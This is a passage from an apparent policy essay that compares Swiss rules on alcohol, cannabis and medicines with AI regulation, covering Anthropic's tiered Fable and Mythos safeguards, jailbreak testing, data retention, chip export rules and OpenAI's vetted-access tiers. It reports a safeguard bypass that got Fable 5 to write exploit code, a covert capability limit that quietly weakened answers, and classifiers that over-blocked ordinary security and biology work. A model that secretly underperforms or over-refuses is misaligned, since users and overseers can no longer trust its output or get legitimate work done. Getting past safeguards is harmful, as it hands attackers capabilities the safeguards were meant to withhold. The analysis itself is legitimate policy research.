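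Even that is hard to prove. Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to get dangerous help from a model, and all fail. If each attempt had a 1 per cent chance of success, all 300 would still fail about 5 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the result only just rules out a 1 per cent success rate at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who also made 300 attempts would have about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The regulator would have to say in advance how much testing is enough, and against what kind of attacker.

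One objection to an approval body is that it may come to serve the companies it oversees, a problem known as regulatory capture. The American Enterprise Institute's *White House AI vetting proposal is bad policy* warns that licensing can become a "competitive moat" around established firms. The secret framework already has some of this effect. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) points out that the companies that have read the rules are large ones, while the government largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Publishing the rules would remove that advantage, but large companies could still bear the cost of compliance more easily, so a high capability threshold would still be needed to spare small developers.

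The other main objection is politicisation. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration secretly naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. Cato adds that a government is more tempted to punish disfavoured companies when their product can generate political speech. Cato opposes an FDA for AI, but concedes that a process established by Congress would have to decide on technical grounds, publish its reasons and hear appeals, and it finds the present arrangement worse in these respects. Both organisations want Congress to legislate, though the Center for American Progress would also give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure and court review.

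I think these objections are stronger against discretion and secrecy than against approval itself. A statute with published criteria would still be open to lobbying, but outsiders could check whether the agency had followed it.

### Licensing models or companies

An approval body could license each model, as with medicines, or the company that makes it, as with distilleries. The US order works by model, since the government decides case by case which ones are covered. This has the advantage of tying approval to what a model can do, so a company with one dangerous model and ten low-risk ones needs approval only for the dangerous one.

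But models change quickly. Anthropic released version 5 of Fable and Mythos on 9 June 2026, version 5.1 on 1 September and version 5.2 on 9 November, 84 and 69 days apart. A 30-day review of each version would take up more than a third of the time between releases, and the 90-day review that the administration first considered would take longer than either interval. Anthropic also replaced some of Fable 5's safety classifiers between versions. A regulator would have to decide whether an old model with a new classifier counts as a new product. Treating it as one would slow down repairs, but otherwise a developer could loosen the safeguards after approval.

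A company licence can set standing duties on testing, security and incident reporting that apply to every version of a model. It can also cover models that the company uses internally but never releases. But a company with excellent procedures can still build something too dangerous to sell, and a small firm without a licence might produce a dangerous model cheaply by retraining an open-weight one. Swiss medicines law deals with the same problem by requiring both a licence for the company and authorisation for the product. An AI equivalent would combine a company licence with a separate review only when a model crosses a defined capability threshold. Routine updates could proceed under the company licence.

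### Quantity limits

The nearest AI equivalent to tool 2, the Swiss limit on growing medicinal cannabis, would be a cap on the computing used to train a model, but the match is poor. A provider may exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations if it accepts extra duties, so the threshold is not a cap. A real cap would limit how capable a model is likely to be, but not how much people can use it. Limiting the cannabis crop limits how much cannabis reaches patients, whereas a developer can copy a trained model at almost no cost and run the copies on as many chips as it can rent.

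A limit on use would be closer to the Swiss rule. Providers already ration use for commercial reasons. When Fable 5 returned in July, for example, subscribers could at first use up to half of their weekly allowance on it. Such a limit does little against an attacker who needs one good answer, but it could do more against distillation, the practice of training a competing model on another model's answers, because that requires many answers. A state applying tool 2 to hosted models would probably do best to start there.

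### Removing dangerous material from training

The Swiss examples of tool 3 are rules on ingredients, such as the definition of beer and the limits on what tobacco products may contain. A model's ingredients are its training data, some of which a developer can leave out. The Next Web (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the Chinese developer Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training data to limit misuse before releasing it on 23 October 2026. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, still above its predecessor's 33 per cent.

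So the removal cancelled 9.5 points of a 57.5-point gain, or about a sixth. The failure rate doubled, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but the new model was still far better at hacking than the one it replaced. The removal may have had a limited effect because breaking into software draws on the same skills as writing and repairing it, and a developer that wants to sell to programmers has little reason to remove those skills. Removal may work better where the danger lies in specialised facts, as it does in parts of biology, though one hacking test is not enough to settle either point.

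Tool 3 has an important advantage for open-weight models, because a user who downloads the weights can leave out the classifiers but cannot switch on knowledge the model never acquired. The user would have to find the missing material and train the model on it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. Any protection from removing that material carries over to the downloaded copies, but it is small, because the model still scores 81 per cent.

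### One model sold as two products

Tool 10 restricts what a seller may offer and to whom, without changing the product. The commission's examples include a rule that bans alcohol sales at high-risk sports matches except in a few controlled VIP areas. Anthropic used much the same arrangement in June 2026, when it sold one model under two names.

Claude Fable 5 was for everyone. Claude Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, was for members of Project Glasswing, a programme for cyber defenders and companies that run critical infrastructure. Both cost 10 dollars per million tokens of input and 50 dollars per million tokens of output. A request to Fable 5 went through these steps:

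1. Classifiers checked the request for signs of three things: cybersecurity work, biology or chemistry, and distillation. They also checked for jailbreaks, and could act on a harmful answer as well as on a request.
2. If no classifier reacted, Fable 5 answered, with effectively the same performance as Mythos 5.
3. If a classifier did react, it stopped Fable 5 from answering, and the system passed the request to Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model.
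4. Opus 4.8 replied, and the user saw a notice of the switch.

Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on both products for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests. It planned a further version for selected biologists, without the biology safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones. The arrangement is therefore better understood as a set of safeguards that Anthropic can turn on or off by subject than as a weak product and a strong one.

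The models launched with one more restriction, which users could not see. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quoted a passage from Anthropic's 319-page technical report on the models, which disclosed that Claude would be less effective on requests aimed at developing frontier language models. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible. The objection seems right to me even if the restriction itself was reasonable, because customers who do not know they are getting a weaker answer may build on it instead of going elsewhere.

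#### The safety margin and what it costs

A classifier cannot determine a user's intent. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A request for help with such work might come from a pharmacologist or from someone who wants to poison people. Anthropic therefore blocks ambiguous requests as well as plainly harmful ones. It also adds a "safety margin", which means the classifiers react even to requests that are probably harmless. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), this margin is much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

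The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks work only for a narrow kind of request, and if that request lies within the margin, the attacker gains only something Anthropic considered nearly harmless. A jailbreak that gets past the margin and unlocks one harmful task is more serious, and a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of harmful tasks, is the most serious.

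Anthropic said the classifiers reacted in under 5 per cent of sessions on average, but this figure does not show how often they interrupted the people most affected. If security specialists and biologists accounted for 4 per cent of sessions, for example, every one of their sessions could have been interrupted and the average could still have been under 5 per cent. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that the system had switched models during his routine work in incident response and basic forensics. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, to avoid holding the model back from everyone else for weeks or months.

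The August update reduced biology-related switches to the fallback model by about 85 per cent in Anthropic's tests, mostly by letting through everyday questions about health and education. Requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the fallback, by then the newer Claude Opus 5, and the company acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research.

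The margin can lower performance even on unrelated work. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) points to a footnote in Anthropic's results for version 5.1. Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, because the cybersecurity safeguards reacted to tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Since the two share the same weights, the gap is an unusually clean measurement of how much a safeguard reduces performance, though on only one benchmark.

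#### Testing the classifiers

Before the launch, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks, and they found no universal one in more than 1,000 hours of testing. Another partner sent Fable 5 harmful requests about cyberattacks, both plainly and with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and it complied with none. That test used single requests, whereas a patient attacker would try a long series. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short initial test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out such jailbreaks, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch them first.

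Within three days of the launch, the US government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Their method led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The export controls followed this report. Anthropic then found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that it tested on the exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce it. Anthropic concluded that the method had reached only into the safety margin.

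That argument is fair if marginal risk is what counts, but it came from the company with the most to lose. The burden of proof in effect fell on the maker, as the Swiss commission would want, but too late, because the model was already on sale. There was also no agreed scale for how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. A licensing body would need a similar scale before it could set a rule for withdrawing a model.

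Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which blocks the Amazon method in over 99 per cent of cases but raises more false alarms in ordinary coding and debugging. According to Anthropic, government researchers who tested the old and new safeguards agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

#### From version 5 to version 5.2

The basic arrangement stayed the same through the next two versions, while access to Mythos became wider and more regular. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced in August that Mythos 5 was available in Claude Security, a product for defensive work, and would soon be added to other companies' defence tools. This creates a level of access between the two products, because customers can use the stronger model in a tool built for one purpose without having general access to it.

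In June, Mythos was available only to existing Glasswing partners, with biology researchers to follow. With version 5.2, in November, organisations could apply for Mythos through two recently expanded verification programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable kept strong safeguards in both fields. The more legitimate specialists Anthropic can verify, the less harm overly strict safeguards do, because specialists whom Fable wrongly blocks can use Mythos instead.

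## Who may sell: permits, number of outlets and online channels

Anthropic decides which safeguards Fable and Mythos have, but other companies sell the models too. The Swiss catalogue has several tools for regulating sellers: the sales permit (tool 5), limits on the number and concentration of outlets (tool 7), rules for online channels (tool 8), limits on hours of sale (tool 9) and training for sales staff (tool 11).

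The seller holds the sales permit, not the customer. In an example from Schneider and colleagues, a Swiss restaurant, shop, fast-food stand or website that sells spirits needs a retail permit from its canton, while the customer only has to be old enough and reasonably sober. A casino needs one permit for its site and another to operate, and the cantons of Vaud and Geneva also license tobacco sellers. An equivalent permit for AI would therefore apply to cloud platforms, resellers and app makers. Vetted access, in which a provider checks the customer, is a separate kind of control.

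### Who sells Claude

According to *Covered Models*, Anthropic's help page on its most capable models, Anthropic sold Fable 5.2 in November 2026 through its own apps and API platform, and three cloud services also sold it: Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Agent Platform and Microsoft Foundry. The cloud companies' roles vary. On Microsoft's service, for example, Microsoft has handled identity, billing and the interface, while Anthropic has run the model. Amazon offers Claude through both Bedrock, where Amazon keeps any data retained for safety checks, and Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic handles that data as it would for a direct customer.

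App makers are a further kind of outlet, and nobody outside the developer can easily count them. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026), from the research and advisory company Forrester, warned companies that any of their software suppliers could switch on a model of this class overnight. A firm that has decided against using Fable may then be using it anyway through its accounting or customer-service software. Forrester told its clients to treat such suppliers as higher risks and write AI safety duties into their contracts.

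### A condition that travels with the model

The clearest example of a condition on sellers is Anthropic's rule on keeping data. Before June 2026, a business could have Anthropic or a cloud company delete its requests and the model's answers immediately, under an arrangement called zero data retention. For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic required everyone to keep this data for 30 days, whether the customer bought the model from Anthropic or from another seller.

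Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that an attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of one request, hoping one gets through. Each version may look unimportant by itself, so a seller that deletes each request after answering it cannot see the pattern.

The condition left cloud companies no choice. *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that the relevant Bedrock setting had only one permitted value for these models. Forrester pointed out that the rule overrode zero-retention contracts customers had already negotiated. Anthropic could also close an outlet, much as a canton can revoke a bar's permit. Three days after the launch, it asked Amazon to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all Bedrock users to comply with the US export controls, while the other Claude models stayed on sale.

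Many customers disliked the condition. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher quoted by InfoQ, argued that Bedrock's whole value had been as neutral ground between companies and model developers. A German user called the change a deal breaker. American healthcare firms had to work out whether they needed a further contract with Anthropic before sending it patient data. Customers who refused the condition could stay on the weaker Opus 4.8. A graded system should work this way, offering less capability where there are fewer safeguards. But the customers most likely to refuse were hospitals, banks and European firms with privacy duties, which nobody had suggested were the likely attackers.

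The stated location of the data has since changed, and the actual location may have too. In June, Amazon told customers that their data would leave its security boundary. Anthropic now says on its help page that data kept for Bedrock customers stay with Amazon and data kept for Google's customers stay with Google.

On 1 September, twelve weeks after introducing the rule, Anthropic announced a looser version. Under Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, a business can keep the monitoring data in its cloud storage, encrypted with its own keys. Automated systems look for signs of serious misuse over a rolling period and send any alert to the customer, whose staff investigate, so no Anthropic employee has to read the data. The technology news site The Stack reported that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy in August. Until the new system is ready, eligible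 customers may use Fable with zero retention for internal business, though the classifiers still check every request.

Sending alerts to the customer makes sense when someone has stolen the customer's credentials, which Anthropic reports has happened, but much less sense when the customer is misusing the model. The new arrangement therefore depends on Anthropic choosing eligible customers well. Some app makers may also extend zero retention to their own business customers on terms agreed with Anthropic, so Anthropic's condition then applies to companies that buy from the app maker rather than from Anthropic.

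Anthropic worked out the looser rule with more than 100 customers, in discussions that included a quarter of the Fortune 100. A public regulator might have made the same concession, because the privacy problem was real, but it would also have had to hear from people who do not buy the model and could be harmed by its misuse.

### From contract to permit

These conditions are contractual, so a reseller that Anthropic cuts off for ignoring them can still sell other developers' models. A public permit would cover sales of every developer's models, so a reseller that lost it would have to leave the business. A permit would also help small developers that cannot dictate terms to Amazon.

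Whether a company that builds on an API needs a permit should depend on how much of the model's ability it passes on. An app that uses Fable to sort a clinic's invoices gives its users almost none of the model's ability to find software flaws, so it probably should not need a permit. A broker that forwards any request to the model passes on everything the developer's safeguards allow, so it should need one, even though it buys the same product at the same price as the invoice app.

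Switzerland's draft law on cannabis products includes a detailed permit scheme for sellers. A parliamentary subcommittee wrote it, and consultation began in September 2025. Each canton would have a monopoly on shop sales but could pass it to a city, company or charity through a ten-year concession. Shops could not operate for profit, and any surplus would go to health measures. They would have to check customers' identity at every purchase. Cantons could send test buyers and revoke the concession for irregularities. Companies that grow or process cannabis could not sell it to the public.

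Sculco, Chavanne and Zobel (2026), in *External review of the preliminary draft of the Swiss cannabis products act*, asked nine specialists from Europe and North America to assess the draft. All nine strongly supported the monopoly and the non-profit rule. They wanted the law to state how many licences cantons could grant in the first five years, with a reassessment afterwards. They also worried about long concessions, because enforcement is expensive and inspectors would in practice make only random checks.

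The specialists' agreement deserves some weight, but less than nine independent judgments would. Frank Zobel, who co-led the work on the Swiss catalogue, also co-wrote the review, and the same federal commission paid for it. The specialists answered a questionnaire at short notice, and most of them read an English summary instead of the law. They also know much more about cannabis markets than about Swiss institutions, as the review acknowledges.

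Test purchases would transfer to AI better than any other rule in the draft. A regulator could open undercover accounts with resellers to check whether they apply the conditions they have accepted. A ten-year concession would be far too long for a market in which Anthropic released three versions of its top model in five months. The rule separating producers from sellers transfers worst. It stops a cannabis grower from promoting its own product at the point of sale, but a developer that sells its own model can see how people misuse it and repair the safeguards. Some of the specialists also thought cannabis companies could easily get round the rule.

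### Fewer shops and safer shops

The Swiss government decides how many casinos may exist. The first gambling law to allow them took effect in the late 1990s and led to a fixed number of 22 concessions. The government now grants licences for twenty years at a time. For alcohol, 22 of the 26 cantons restrict sales in places such as vending machines, kiosks or swimming pools. The alcohol review by Babor and colleagues includes limits on outlet density among its "Good Practices".

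Density can affect drinking through travel, competition and visibility. A nearby shop makes a purchase easier, several shops close together may cut prices to win customers, and each shopfront reminds passers-by that the product is there. The effect on travel is easy to calculate in a simplified case. If shops lie at random across a region, with *d* shops per square kilometre, then

average distance to the nearest shop = 1 / (2√*d*)

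so four times as many shops halve the distance. The specialists on cannabis suggested at most two shops per 100,000 people as a starting point, which would be about 180 for Switzerland's population of some nine million. Halving that number would lengthen the average trip by about 41 per cent, provided the remaining shops followed the same pattern.

Almost all the specialists thought the right number of shops depends on the law's main aim. More shops make sense if the aim is to draw customers away from illegal dealers, and fewer if it is to protect health and minors. Either way, they wanted to avoid clusters of shops, and some thought a limit would prevent a "race to the bottom" on price.

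North American experience is consistent with this view but does not prove it. Sculco and colleagues report that most legal cannabis markets there have seen more outlets, stronger products, lower prices and more regular use, particularly among adults. Quebec's state-owned, non-profit monopoly has displaced illegal sales about as well as the more commercial systems and has done better on consumption and other social and health indicators. But Quebec also restricts its products more tightly, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the number of shops. The kind of seller may also matter. SWI swissinfo.ch's *Legal Swiss cannabis sales 'promote safer consumption'* (2026) reported that regulated sales in pharmacies encourage a shift towards lower-risk use.

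Travel doesn't matter for an AI model, because a single API can serve everyone with an internet connection. If Anthropic withdrew Fable from all three cloud services, people could still buy it from Anthropic in a few minutes. Visibility still has some effect, because a companion character that appears in every messaging app will attract people who would never have looked for one. Limiting such placements might reduce dependence, but it would do little to stop someone who wants to attack a hospital and is looking for the most capable model.

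For that kind of risk, outlets matter because a check can fail at each one. Suppose a customer whom every seller should refuse applies to all of them. Four large cloud companies each wrongly accept the customer 1 per cent of the time, while smaller brokers each do so 10 per cent of the time. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the mistakes are independent.

| Sellers | Chance that the customer gets in somewhere |
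|---|---|
| 4 cloud companies and 20 brokers | 88% |
| 4 cloud companies and 10 brokers | 67% |
| 4 cloud companies and 20 brokers that check equally well | 21% |

Closing half the brokers helps much less than bringing all of them up to the cloud companies' standard. The number of sellers still matters for enforcement, because a regulator can inspect 20 brokers properly but not 20,000. A sensible AI version of tool 7 would limit permits to the number the regulator can supervise, rather than try to make the model inconvenient to buy.

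A seller's checks can fail after the sale if someone steals a legitimate customer's credentials and uses the account, as Anthropic reports has happened. Anthropic adds that such cases are hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. A new sales channel can also bypass checks that work elsewhere. InfoQ found that Amazon sold Fable 5 through an interface that recorded its activity in a different log from the rest of Bedrock, so a customer's existing security alarms could have missed an employee switching on data sharing.

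Having many outlets also splits up the evidence when an attacker uses several accounts. One seller may see a few harmless-looking requests while another sees the rest. The original 30-day rule was partly meant to address this problem. Storing the data separately with each customer could bring it back, and Anthropic does not explain in its announcement how the new system would connect the parts of an attack spread across two companies.

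### Online sales across borders

Swiss law has separate rules for online sales. It forbids the mail-order sale of medicines, with narrow exceptions. It also blocks foreign providers of online lotteries and sports betting, because only two organisations, Swisslos and Loterie Romande, may offer these games. A foreign company can still enter the online casino market as the partner of a Swiss provider.

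The draft cannabis law would give the federal government a monopoly on online sales, which it could use, hand to one organisation or leave unused. The specialists liked the central control, but said that identity is harder to check online and at the door, and that a canton that keeps certain products out of its shops could not effectively stop residents from ordering them. One specialist thought that shops were enough, and that a shop could deliver to people unable to visit.

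Almost all sales of AI models happen online. Switzerland blocks foreign sellers from reaching its residents, but in the best-known restriction on AI models, American developers turn away customers abroad. OpenAI and Anthropic, for instance, do not offer their services in China. This block should be easier to enforce than one against a foreign betting site because the seller cooperates. But it relies on where a connection appears to come from, which may reveal little about who is using the answers. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said it had already found large-scale attempts to copy Claude's abilities into competing models in authoritarian countries.

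Countries that import AI could instead adapt the partnership rule for casinos and admit a foreign model only through a local seller with a permit, who would answer to local authorities if the permit's conditions were broken. A small country would have more control over this seller than it has over a developer in California, though the developer might decide that the market was too small to be worth the trouble.

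#### Checking who rents the chips

The United States has increasingly turned to the companies that provide computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls within the Department of Commerce, proposed in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) that American companies renting out computing infrastructure verify the identity of their foreign customers. In January 2026 the bureau made certain chips, including Nvidia's H200, eligible for case-by-case export to China. The conditions include customer identity checks and safeguards on remote access, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

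A much broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Until then, a Chinese company that could not import an advanced American chip might be able to rent the same chip in a data centre elsewhere. The bureau's announcement, Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), presents the rule as a way to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how it works:

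1. A company wants to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world.
2. It knows that the data centre will provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
3. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chips' combined speed, at one data centre or across several linked ones.
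4. Above that threshold, the supplier needs a licence. The requirement also applies if the data centre starts serving such customers later.

An H200 scores about 15,800 on this measure, so the threshold equals about 760 of them. Data centres that already provided more than this have 90 days to get a licence if they want to continue. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social networks. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. There is an exception for American-owned companies that meet reporting requirements.

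This licence is the closest thing in AI to a state permit for sellers, although it covers supplying chips to the data centre and does not directly authorise the sale of computing power. It has a clear advantage over a regional block because it applies by ownership, so the Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese wherever its staff connect from. Chips are also much easier to count than requests to a model.

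The rule's weak point is that it relies on data centres and chip exporters to investigate who owns their customers, including through indirect control, and customers have every reason to make that difficult. The threshold also applies to each data centre or linked group separately. This may not matter much for training a frontier model, which needs many chips working closely together, but it matters more for running finished models, which a company can do on smaller groups of chips in different places.

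The bureau says it is targeting companies in countries of concern that train advanced models, and a threshold of several hundred chips suits that purpose. That threshold offers little protection against a criminal who needs one dangerous answer from a model already on sale. The rule also formally removed an export classification for model weights that the previous administration had created and nobody had enforced. It is too early to say how well the new controls work. The bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

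### Closing hours and trained staff

Five cantons restrict the hours at which shops may sell alcohol, and the draft cannabis law would close cannabis shops from 10 pm to 6 am. Someone who runs out of alcohol late at night may go without if the shops are closed. A program that sends requests to an API can wait until morning, so eight closed hours would delay a patient attacker by at most eight hours, and an attacker could avoid even that delay by using a server in another time zone. Limiting sales hours would not prevent late-night use of a companion app either, because the sale may have happened months earlier.

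Part of the idea could still be useful. A reseller could open new high-volume accounts only when employees are on duty to review them, or pause the riskiest functions when nobody is available to respond to an alert.

Various cantons also make a liquor licence conditional on a further qualification or authorisation. The draft cannabis law would require shop staff to learn about harm reduction and the early detection of problems. The specialists doubted that this could achieve much. Some wanted to keep the training light because sales staff often lack public health expertise and may give poor advice. They suggested involving health or social workers instead.

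Most people buy access to a model without dealing with a salesperson, so there are no sales staff to train for those purchases. The people who make decisions are the employees who approve resellers, account managers at cloud companies and, under Anthropic's new arrangement, the customers' own staff who investigate alerts. Anthropic restricts human review of the data it holds to a small group of approved employees and records every access. Customers told the company that their own reviewers were already trained and cleared to handle confidential material. But a bank's compliance officer may know who can read a client's file and still fail to recognise a request that would help someone make a virus more dangerous. A permit could require each seller or large customer to name someone with the relevant technical training, and set a deadline for that person to act on an alert.

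## Who may buy: vetted access to the most capable models

None of the 26 tools is a general permit for buyers, so an adult in Switzerland can buy wine, cigarettes or a lottery ticket without a licence. Such a permit is conceivable, since the alcohol review by Babor and colleagues lists permits for individual drinkers among its "Good Practices".

Tool 4, which restricts the type of sales outlet, is the closest in the catalogue to vetted access. Schneider and colleagues illustrate it with category A of the Swiss narcotics list, which contains morphine, fentanyl, cocaine and methamphetamine as well as medicinal cannabis. Medicinal cannabis requires a prescription filled by a pharmacy or a dispensing doctor, and the same rule applies to the others. The rule formally restricts outlets, but in practice it also selects individual buyers. AI companies do this too when they reserve a model for people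 whose identity and purpose they have checked.

### A prescription compared with an approval

| Question | Prescription for a narcotic | Vetted access to an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges the need? | A doctor, who usually does not sell the drug | The company that sells the model, sometimes together with a government |
| For what purpose? | Treating one patient | A kind of work, such as testing the applicant's own systems |
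| For how long? | Until the prescribed quantity runs out | Often with no fixed end, though the company can suspend it |
| With what record? | The prescription and the pharmacy's record of what it supplied | The application, and often the requests and answers too |
| Who answers for a mistake? | The doctor and the pharmacist | Largely the customer, under the contract |

An AI company that vets its own customers fills the roles of maker, doctor and pharmacist, which creates a conflict of interest. It earns money from each approval and risks a scandal if it approves the wrong person, so it has reason to prefer large, well-known customers to obscure ones, whatever their actual risk. By contrast, most doctors who prescribe morphine earn nothing from its sale, and a pharmacist who doubts a prescription can query it. Swiss law does accept a milder form of this conflict in doctors who dispense the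 drugs they prescribe.

A company that vets a security tester mostly asks whether the applicant will harm someone else, whereas a doctor writing a prescription asks whether the drug will do the patient more good than harm. The company's approval is therefore in some ways more like a gun permit. It is also less specific than a prescription, which names a drug and a quantity, because an approved customer can send as many requests as its budget and the provider's usage limits allow.

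An AI provider gets much better records than a pharmacist, who knows what a patient took home but not whether the patient swallowed it or sold it. The provider can see every use of its model unless it has agreed not to monitor it.

The comparison is least favourable to AI on responsibility for mistakes. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to accept terms under which the customer covers OpenAI's costs if someone uses the approved credentials in breach of those terms and a third party claims damages. The clause does not stop a victim from suing OpenAI, and it does not apply to government bodies that cannot legally agree to it. OpenAI can also suspend access at its sole discretion, without a refund. A doctor who prescribes recklessly can lose the right to practise, but no outside authority licenses the AI company employees who approve applicants. Their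 reasons to be careful are mostly reputation and fear of government intervention.

### OpenAI's programme for cybersecurity

OpenAI began piloting Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains the need for it with the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer who wants to fix the code or from someone planning to attack it. Individuals could pass an automated identity check to get fewer refusals, while teams needed an invitation to use more permissive models. OpenAI also set aside $10 million in API credits for defensive work.

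In April OpenAI widened the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and added higher tiers. Customers in the top tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer requests and can analyse compiled software without the source code. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) promises "clear, objective criteria" and automated checks, so that the company does not decide arbitrarily who gets access.

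OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows what each access level allowed in May, using a published flaw in React Server Components, a technology for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 declined to write code that exploits the flaw and offered a scanner or detection rules instead. For a vetted user, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to try it on, but would not run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the version for the top level, built a tool for attacking the live site and tried it on the test server.

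At that point the top level mainly offered fewer refusals, since OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber to be more permissive and did not expect it to be much better at hacking than GPT-5.5. An update in June widened the gap in ability slightly. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports a score of 85.6 per cent on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known software flaws, against 81.8 per cent for GPT-5.5. In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which its *GPT‑6 Cyber* presents as a major leap in finding and fixing flaws. The top level therefore now controls access to greater ability as well as fewer refusals. Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the model to a small number of approved customers because it could greatly strengthen cyberattacks in the wrong hands.

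The present tiers date from 10 August, when OpenAI divided the programme, by then called Daybreak, into Blue and Red. Many defenders had been complaining of high refusal rates, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported. Days earlier, OpenAI had delayed its general model Astra because it reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests. The OpenAI help page gives the tiers as they stood in late 2026:

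| Tier | Who can get it | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary customers | General models with the usual safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on older general models, up to the Sol and Luna versions of GPT-6, when analysing malware or checking patches, for instance |
| Daybreak Red | Approved businesses | GPT-5.6 Cyber, and fewer refusals on newer general models such as GPT-6.2 Astra, for penetration testing (authorised trial attacks) and exploit development |
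| Red with a further approval | Selected Red organisations | GPT-6 Cyber |

Blue, the middle tier, is worth less than its place in the table suggests. Its members get the same refusals as everyone else on Astra and on the GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 models. OpenAI says it is working on extending the lower refusals on Astra to Blue. Until it does, Blue loses value with each new release.

An individual applying for Blue must be at least 18, have a paid plan, pass an identity check and own a physical security key. An organisation describes its security work and what it wants the model for. Neither a contract nor a purchase guarantees approval. After approval, Daybreak stays off until an administrator enables it for particular people or projects, and in OpenAI's coding app the user then switches it on for a request. Switching it on this way is more like a prescription than the approval is, because it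 ties the extra permission to a particular task.

Members may use Daybreak only internally, on systems they own or have explicit permission to test. Security companies that want to build the models into products for their customers must join a separate partner programme, which began in June with GPT-5.5.

### Access for biologists

OpenAI has two access routes for biology. The broader one, Trusted Access for Biology Research, lets vetted organisations use OpenAI's general models for legitimate biological work. The research must fit the institution's mission, so a bank could not easily get approval to study viruses. The applicant must also confirm that it has channels for reporting misconduct, controls against insiders who misuse their position, and a named person who oversees access. It must tell OpenAI of any suspected misuse within 24 hours.

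The second route gives access to GPT-Rosalind, a family of specialised models for work such as designing proteins and planning experiments. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced it in April for qualified companies and institutions in the United States. Early customers included Amgen, Moderna and the Allen Institute. Applicants had to show that they did legitimate research with a clear public benefit, had good governance and securely controlled who used the model. On 11 September, OpenAI opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide.

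*GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers of access to OpenAI's Rosalind. Discovery is for everyday tasks such as reviewing literature and interpreting protocols, and uses an older model with stricter monitoring. Research is for frontier work and includes the newer GPT-6 Rosalind Research, which is so far available only to a limited set of organisations. Moving from Discovery to Research requires a new review. One authorised member of the organisation applies, and after the review a verified owner or administrator must accept the terms before anyone can start. OpenAI also sponsors access for trusted developers who build defences against biological threats, as *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* explains.

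### Project Glasswing

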